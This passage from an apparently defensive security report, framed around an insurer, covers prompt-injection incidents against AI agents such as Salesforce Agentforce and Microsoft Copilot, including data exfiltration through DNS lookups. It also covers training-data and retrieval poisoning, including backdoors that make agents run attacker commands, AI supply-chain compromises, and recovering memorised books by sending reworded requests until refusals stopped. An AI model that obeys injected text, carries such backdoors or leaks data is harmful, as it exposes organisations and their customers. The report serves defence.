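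*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack in which a stranger submits an enquiry with hidden instructions through a form, which saves it as a record. When an agent later processes the record as part of its normal work, the model treats the contents as instructions and uses its query tool to fetch other customers' details. In Zenity's demonstration, these were company names and deal sizes, but the tool could have reached anything else the agent was allowed to query.

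Salesforce guarded against the last step with a control called Trusted URLs, which removes unapproved web addresses from an agent's output. Zenity bypassed it using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a computer can contact a website, it looks up the site's name, and the lookup normally ends at a server that the owner of the name controls. If the name contains stolen data, the owner of the name receives that data even if the computer never opens the page.

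The untrusted input was a web form, the private data was the company's sales records, and the way out was a directory lookup. Zenity reported the flaw to Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce closed the gap in its address filter on 18 August. The fix blocked the way out but did not give the model a reliable way to tell an enquiry from an instruction. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that, besides stealing data, an attacker could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, where colleagues would be inclined to trust them.

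Salesforce had dealt with a very similar attack, ForcedLeak, a year earlier. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that it also entered through the Web-to-Lead form. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, the September 2025 fix stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Nine months later, Zenity reported another way to get data out.

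Copilot has a similar history. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, in which Varonis researchers combined an injection with two conventional software flaws to take emails, calendar entries and files. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced on 3 December three more chains that steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. Almost any feature that contacts the outside world can carry data, so a supplier that blocks each route as researchers report it will probably be doing so for a long time.

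### Why a low success rate can still be dangerous

Suppose that an injection works on the insurer's assistant once in a hundred attempts. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, two attempts both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. For a success rate p and n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

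With p = 1% and n = 200, the chance that at least one email succeeds is about 87%. It passes 50% at the 69th email. If the developer reduces p to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 emails to pass 50%. That is an improvement, but not much of an obstacle to someone who automates the sending.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured results can fall well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's own tests of the later Opus 4.6.

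| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, the same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an injection would always work in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest. The average success rate would be 1%, but 200 attempts in the same situation would either all succeed or all fail. Most real tests fall between this extreme and one in which each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

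Other departures from independence help the attacker. If he can see why an attempt failed, he can improve the next one, so p rises with successive attempts. He can also send one email to many organisations. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on testing published with the model), Anthropic points out that the same email in a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that falls for it. Organisations that use the same assistant are likely to resist or fall for the same attacks. An insurer might therefore see no successful attack for years, then suffer one that could also affect many of its competitors that morning.

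Detection can keep n small, because the insurer can block a sender after a few suspicious messages. This works only if the insurer notices the messages and the sender does not change address.

### What current tests measure

In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, compares 22 models on office work. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and planted attacks in them, based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. Attack success rates ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. Across the original 21 models, 34.9% of attacks succeeded.

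| Model | Attack success rate | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the top few models is uncertain. They correspond to roughly 200 runs per model. If PromptArmor ran each scenario five times, as its note "k=5" seems to mean, there were only about forty different scenarios, and the true uncertainty is larger than these margins. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too big to be due to chance. Newer models from OpenAI and xAI did much better than their predecessors, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than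 Kimi K3. An insurer that updates its model should therefore test it again.

Developers report lower figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to injection among Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety. However, Opus 5 had a 10.0% attack success rate in FrontierBreach.

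Zero successes in 129 scenarios also does not rule out a low true success rate. If each scenario counts as one trial, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in about one such test out of twenty.

Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attempts and one in 35 indirect attempts succeeded. A claims assistant that reads email is mainly exposed to indirect attacks.

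These results differ partly because the tests measure different things. The setting matters a great deal. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attackers usually got through eventually when it operated a screen. Tests also differ in whether attackers use a fixed set of attacks or adapt them, and in whether the target is the model alone or a whole product. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, a classifier could pass a suspicious request to an older model, so the results describe the classifier and both models together. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) sensibly changes one variable at a time, using adaptive attacks on 14 models.

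The testers' interests also matter. PromptArmor sells services and promotes its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. Attacks chosen because they work make models look weaker than they would against an average fraudster. A developer has the opposite incentive and can choose which tests to emphasise. Anthropic has published some poor results, including the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which makes its better figures somewhat more credible. Gray Swan tests models commercially, but it designed its public contest with British and American government institutes and several developers. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and at least one succeeded against every model.

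An insurer choosing a model should look for a test that resembles its own deployment, lets attackers adapt, and states how many attempts they made. Better still, the insurer can plant harmless instructions in test emails and count how often its own assistant follows them.

### Training and detection filters

Developers can train a model to ignore injections by showing it examples. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model that automatically looks for attacks, which OpenAI then uses to make other models more resistant. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already "saturated" the common tests, meaning that they scored too high for the results to be very informative. An organisation that rents a model only has to choose a good one to benefit from this kind of training. In FrontierBreach, switching from Grok 4.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon would have reduced successful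 attacks by a factor of almost 40, which is more than could be expected of most filters.

A detection filter checks text before the model reads it, or the model's output before anyone acts on it. Filters are easy to add and catch crude attacks. But Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and Anthropic's added safeguards only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 on screen tasks.

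False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurer receives 20,000 emails a month, five of which contain injections. A filter catches four of the five but also stops 1% of ordinary email, so the claims handlers must check about 200 ordinary emails to find four attacks. If they tire of this and approve everything in the queue, those four attacks get through as well.

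Published results for filters and training have often been too optimistic because the testers used attacks that were already known. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI agents for the US government, concluded from its own experiments that evaluations must adapt to each new system. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

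Filters still have some use despite that result, because many real attackers will not bother to adapt. But the result means that a filter's success rate against known attacks is close to a best case. Developers have since put more effort into automated attackers that learn, such as GPT-Red, while other researchers have concentrated on defences that do not depend on the model's judgement.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

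A modest form of separation is to mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Reddy and Gujral recommend putting tags around this text and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them. They suggest that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but tags don't provide one because, like a rule in the system instructions, they are only more text in the model's input.

CaMeL, a system that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the security boundary outside the model. Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to pay the invoice in a customer's email if the policy covers it. One model receives only the handler's request and writes a short program to read the email, extract the amount, check the policy and pay the account on file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. Ordinary software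 runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the insurer's rules before each action.

A hidden instruction to pay a different account then has no effect, because no step of the program takes an account number from the email. A hidden instruction could still change the amount that the second model returns, say from £320 to £480. CaMeL prevents the email from changing which steps the assistant takes, but it can't verify the email's contents.

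The separation makes the assistant less flexible. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The insurer also has to write the rules, and somebody has to maintain them. The approach suits tasks whose steps the assistant can plan in advance. If the handler tells the assistant to "do whatever this customer needs", the plan depends on the untrusted email, and the software has to refuse, ask the handler, or weaken the separation.

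Later systems such as FIDES and Progent apply related ideas: labels that follow data through the agent, and fixed rules about which tools it may use. Several of them stop nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, but a fixed set of test attacks is a poor guide to how they would perform against a determined attacker, who would look for gaps in the rules. However, the attacker can no longer succeed just by finding more persuasive wording. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from rebuilt versions of reported incidents. Five current models caused no harm when the user had to confirm actions or when software tracked the flow of data. Checks that matched the text of an action were less effective because rephrased attacks still got past them.

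### Removing one of the three ingredients

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak private data if a prompt injection succeeds. An organisation can prevent this kind of leak by removing any one of the three, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

The insurer could do this differently for each assistant. Least privilege already keeps most of the private data from the one that reads customers' emails. An assistant that searches all the company's files could refuse email from outside. A third, which analyses medical reports from strangers, could run on a server with no internet connection and show its answers as plain text, without links or images.

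Each restriction removes something useful. Employees like Copilot because it combines outside email with internal files, and EchoLeak exploited that combination. Blocking communication is also harder than it sounds, as the Teams service and the DNS lookup showed. Blocking all of a server's connections by default and allowing only the few it needs is probably safer than trying to list every bad destination.

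The rule covers only stolen data. An assistant that approves a false claim damages integrity without sending any secret to anyone, so the insurer still needs the payment limits it enforces outside the model.

### Containment or resistance

One argument is that organisations can only contain prompt injection, not eliminate it, because models still receive instructions and data in one stream and training cannot guarantee that they will ignore instructions hidden in the data. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Attackers can easily keep trying, and a single large leak may be impossible to undo.

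The opposing argument is that security rarely depends on guarantees. People also receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, and a good claims handler does not pay a stranger just because she receives a letter instructing her to. Models may acquire similar judgement. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Claude Opus, and from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, happened within a short time. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, those without an attacker caused more harm than injections did for all five models. If resistance keeps improving, most criminals may find it easier to deceive an employee than a model.

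Both arguments can be right. There is now strong evidence that better models make successful injections rarer. The evidence that any model can withstand a patient attacker who adapts is much weaker, and ReLeak suggests that the products built around models still have vulnerabilities. The insurer's decision should therefore depend on how much harm a single successful injection could do. If the most an attacker could obtain is a £500 payment to an existing customer, a resistant model and a monthly check of the accounts may be enough. If an attacker could obtain the whole claims database, even the 2.4% success rate against Gemini 4 Carbon is far too high, and the insurer should restrict the assistant's access before connecting it to email.

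## Tampering with training data, documents and third-party components

A prompt injection reaches the assistant while it is working. An attacker can also tamper in advance with something the assistant depends on, such as the model's training text, a policy document in the retrieval store, or a software package. The attacker may never contact the insurer, and the harm may appear months later in a system that passed all its tests.

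### Training data

Poisoning means altering training data or stored documents so that a model later gives wrong or harmful output. In pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison the data. In post-training, they use smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn the model into a useful assistant. This data is harder to reach, although outside contractors write some of it. An organisation that trains a model further on its own records (fine-tuning) has to trust everyone who could have edited those records.

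Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker chose. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, often 0.1%, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take more documents. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all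 the largest, received 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest read 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models that received either half or twice the standard amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. To teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, each one began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

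The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which can make a service unusable but doesn't let an attacker steal anything. The team did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The team also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its old claims therefore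 can't rely on thousands of good records to cancel out a few hundred bad ones.

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies one possible route, which is to add text to other people's websites through comment sections and other public discussion pages. The paper also introduces a method for estimating how much of this text remains after developers have collected and filtered their data.

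In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour than the 250-document experiment had a year earlier, and followed it through post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of that text, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address, so the attacker could replace the program at any time without changing the model again.

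Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, that explicitly paired the command with the trigger. The prose versions are harder to filter out, and they also worked much better, perhaps because training on clean data teaches a model new ways to reply without correcting a false fact it has already learned.

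The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on the computers of a company that uses Anthropic's products, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant one. With this trigger and the prose documents, attack success rates after all the clean training were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

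These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had the same chance on each try, 8% per try would be enough to give 92.7%. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. The amount of text that reliably produced gibberish was therefore far too little to reliably produce a malicious command, at least in a model of this size. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody has published a test at their scale.

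An organisation that rents a model cannot inspect the model's training data. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers favour trusted sources, but expect filtering to be difficult, because there is very little planted text, it looks normal, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out, and to restrict what it can do. The insurer needs the same limits against prompt injection anyway.

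### Stored documents

Anyone who can write to the retrieval store can poison it. At the insurer, this could be an employee, a contractor, a customer whose attachments the system files automatically, or the editor of an outside website that the system copies into the store. The effect begins when a search first selects the altered passage and lasts until someone corrects the passage.

If a departing employee changes a limit in a policy document from £500 to £5,000, the assistant will quote the wrong limit and cite a genuine company file as its source. A filter that looks for injected instructions will miss the change, because the passage contains none. A large document store offers little protection, because the attacker only has to match the wording of likely questions closely enough for the search program to choose the false passage. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five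 texts per target question to a store of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time.

The insurer can let only a few people change policy documents, and keep unreviewed customer files in a separate store that the assistant never uses to answer questions about cover. It can also record who added each passage and keep old versions so that it can undo changes. It needs to keep similar records for an agent's memory.

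### Misleading documentation for code generators

AI tools that write code often read the documentation of the software libraries they use. Anyone who contributes to an open-source library can try to add a sentence that recommends an outdated encryption method "for backward compatibility". A human reviewer may think this is reasonable. If a tool later follows the advice, an attacker may be able to exploit the resulting code.

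*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports on 2,800 trials with four models. A quarter of the trials used neutral prompts. The others included direct instructions to write insecure code, hints such as "quick prototype, skip validation", or insecure examples to copy. Averaged across the models, the share of outputs with a security flaw rose from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4% with the others. Direct instructions worked best, with an average success rate of 55%, compared with 17.5% for hints.

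The study then estimates the effect on an organisation if 5% of the documentation available to its tool is misleading:

0.05 × 37.4% + 0.95 × 3.5% = 5.2%

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are doubtful because both averages give the four models equal weight. The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of two models, 500 on another and only 300 on GPT-4. Weighting the models by number of trials, or using only one model, changes the result.

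| Model | Flaw rate, neutral prompts | Flaw rate, misleading prompts | Expected rate at 5% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 2.0% | 22.7% | 3.0% |
| CodeLlama | 12.0% | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 68.7% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| Average, equal weights | 3.5% | 37.4% | 5.2% |
| Average, weighted by trials | 5.0% | 31.2% | 6.3% |

The misleading documents raise the flaw rate by about half when every model counts equally, and by about a quarter when models are weighted by their number of trials. These averages don't describe any single model, so an organisation that uses only one should look at that model's row.

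The calculation also treats 5% of documents as if they were 5% of outputs, but a tool may read several documents for each request. If it reads ten random documents, about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) of requests will include at least one misleading document, and the expected flaw rate rises to about 17%, based on the study's averages. Real tools don't choose documents at random, so one misleading page about a popular library could do more harm than a hundred about obscure libraries.

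The published results are also inconsistent. GPT-4's flaw rate under misleading prompts is 40.0% in the summary by model, but averages 33.3% across the three types of attack and 26.4% across the five types of flaw. The study describes equal numbers of trials in each group, so these figures should be the same. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The study is reasonable evidence that misleading documentation can make generated code less secure, but its percentages are not a sound basis for estimating an organisation's risk today.

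Del Orbe and colleagues also built a detector that checks both the prompt and the finished code. It caught 89.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.3% of legitimate prompts. They tested it on a held-out fifth of their own data, but did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. They recommend that organisations review generated code and treat outside documentation as carefully as outside code.

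### Model files

An organisation that runs its own model usually downloads it from a public sharing site. An attacker can upload a harmful, altered copy under a similar name, or take over a trusted publisher's account.

A model file may contain ordinary malicious code. Files in Python's older pickle format can run commands when a program loads them, so the attack takes effect before the model produces any output. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and some descriptive text, which prevents this attack, but the program that reads the file can still have flaws, as the SGLang case showed.

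The numbers themselves may also contain a backdoor, which a safe file format does not prevent and malware scans may not detect. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, lets the insurer confirm that it has exactly the file the publisher released. This check detects a swapped file, but not a backdoor that the publisher added deliberately or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data.

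### The backdoored LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold keys to all of them. Programmers install it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages (ready-made code for use in other programs). Some organisations have LiteLLM without choosing it, because an agent framework or MCP server they installed depends on it.

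On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links them to a campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a scanner that looks for security problems in software. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without specifying which version to use. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say they believe an altered copy of the scanner read the project's permanent publishing credentials, which were available to every step of the build. The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI without changing the main public source code, so a programmer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

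According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were designed to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and send them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public warning thread, while hundreds of bots filled it with irrelevant posts.

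LiteLLM reported that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because its detailed timeline shows that the first report of the problem took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads while they were available. The number of victims is probably much lower, because one automated system can install the same package many times a day.

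LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would suggest about 260,000 installs during the attack. PyPI infers that 40–50% of installs automatically fetched the latest version. The others were set to use a specific older version, or "pinned" to it. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, also used pinned versions, and its users were not affected.

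Pinning a version number is weaker than pinning a hash. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen publishing credential could add a new file to an old PyPI release, so a programmer who requested the same version as before might have received different code. PyPI announced that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that it knew of no case of anyone abusing the gap (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a programmer also records the hash, the installer refuses any file that does not match.

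PyPI also recommends a delay, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and those of another package, Telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But the delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the organisation makes an exception for them.

### Package names that a model invents

Models that write code sometimes suggest installing packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask popular models common programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious packages under those names on a public registry. Programmers or coding agents that follow the suggestion then install the attacker's package. Nothing looks wrong, because the name matches the instructions and the installation succeeds.

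The attack relies on models' tendency to invent the same package names repeatedly. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models and found that about 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. The researchers then repeated prompts that had produced an invented name ten times each, and 43% of the names appeared every time. The models tested are now old, and current ones may invent fewer names.

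Hashes don't help with the first installation, since the organisation would record the hash of the attacker's file. Checking that the package exists doesn't help either once the attacker has registered it. A list of approved packages helps if coding agents need a person's approval to install anything else. Someone then has to investigate each new package, starting with who publishes it and whether any established project uses it.

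### An agent tool that turned malicious

An agent's tools can change after an organisation has approved them. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, an impostor published postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It was a working MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of emails to an outside server.

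The intended recipients still got their emails, so nobody had an obvious reason to investigate. If the insurer's claims assistant had used this tool, the impostor could have read its letters to customers about their injuries and bank details. This would not have required prompt injection or any error by the model.

The fifteen clean versions all appeared within about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), so a three-day delay would not have been long enough. The developer deleted the package from npm after the security company Koi made contact, but The Stack notes that anyone who had installed it still had to remove their own copy.

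The insurer can approve a tool by its hash instead of its name, so that any change requires a new approval. In the ROGUE-AI test of tools that changed after approval, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions with approval by name and in none of 16 with approval by hash. This works for code that the insurer runs itself. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the insurer can hash the tool's description, but the supplier can change the code without changing the description.

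### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

A supplier may also hold keys to the organisation's systems. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company, and customers connect it to their Salesforce records, email and other services. Each connection uses an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password. (It has nothing to do with the tokens of text that models process.)

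The Record reports that an intruder got into a Salesloft GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later stole customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to other systems. On 9 August, the thief also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

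The requests reached Salesforce with valid tokens for an approved application. The thief later deleted the query jobs but not the logs, so customers could still check for signs of theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

Okta, which sells login software, used Drift and was also a target. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen token to access Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted such requests only from approved internet addresses. Such direct evidence that a safeguard stopped a real attack is rare, although it comes from a company that sells related products. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that the company also escaped a similar attack on another supplier, Gainsight, that autumn.

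Few companies had taken the same precaution. According to CyberScoop, setting up the address restrictions is manual, often laborious and requires help from every supplier. Okta found that many suppliers don't offer the feature. The restrictions would also fail if a thief sent requests through the supplier's own approved servers. In the Drift case, the intruder had already reached the cloud environment that held the tokens, but used them from other addresses.

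Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use them. They would have helped only partly here, because the thief also stole refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Okta recommends tokens that are cryptographically tied to the program that requested them, so that a copy is useless on another machine. The insurer can also limit what each token permits, since a chat agent that books sales calls does not need to export thousands of support cases.

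### Tested and untested safeguards

Most of the advice in this area rests on reasoning about how attacks work, and controlled tests are scarce.

| What the safeguard protects | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trusted sources and filtering | Recommended; untested against poison written as ordinary prose |
| Stored documents | Restricted write access, recorded authors, old versions | Recommended |
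| Generated code | A detector for misleading context | Tested, but not against attackers who adapt |
| Model files | Formats that cannot contain program code | Prevents one kind of attack by design; no effect on backdoors in the model |
| Packages | Fixed versions | Protected users of LiteLLM's official image |
| Packages | Hashes | Detects any changed file by design |
| Packages | A three-day delay | Would have blocked the LiteLLM attack but not postmark-mcp |
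| Agent tools | Approval by hash | Tested in a small experiment |
| Supplier connections | Approved internet addresses | Stopped a real attack on Okta |
| Supplier connections | Short-lived tokens, or tokens tied to one program | Recommended |
| All components | An inventory, and testing in isolation | Recommended |

An inventory lists every model, package, tool and supplier connection, including packages that other packages install. It saves time after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. When the LiteLLM attack became public, organisations without an inventory had to search their build records to find out whether they had installed the malicious versions. LiteLLM published scripts for this search and told anyone affected to replace every password and key on the affected machine.

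Testing in isolation means running a new component on a machine that has no real data or keys, and watching what it does. This could well have exposed the LiteLLM malware when it tried to contact an unfamiliar address. It could also have exposed version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, if the tester had checked every recipient of a test email, but tests of the fifteen earlier versions would have found nothing. The insurer therefore has to repeat the test for each update. Even then, testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor in a model unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

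## Extracting confidential data from a model, or copying the model

A model can leak information through its answers even if it has no tools and no connection to company data. Training fits the model's parameters to the training text, and an attacker can sometimes recover parts of that text with the right prompts. A competitor can also collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation.

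| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Who is mainly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of memorised text | Permission to send prompts, and usually the opening words of a document | Passages of training text, nearly word for word | Model developers, and organisations that fine-tune on their own records |
| Membership inference | A copy of the record, and ideally the probabilities the model assigns to words | Knowledge that the record was in the training data | Organisations that fine-tune on records of a sensitive group |
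| Model inversion | Many outputs, ideally with numerical scores | An approximate reconstruction of training or input data | Organisations that train on personal data or store numerical versions of documents |
| Copying | Many accounts, and money for requests | A model with some of the same abilities | Organisations that sell access to a model |

If an insurer only rents a standard model, and the contract forbids the supplier from training on its conversations with the model, the model's parameters contain none of the insurer's records.

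### Memorised text in commercial models

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

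The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly misspelled and reordered versions of the request until one worked. They compared the output with the book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which are too long to match by chance.

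| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model had memorised. They told the developers about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some systems three months later.

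A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a customer's insurance claim may appear only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many of an insurer's records an attacker could recover. But it shows that training a model to refuse such requests does not remove the text it has memorised.

### Fine-tuned models

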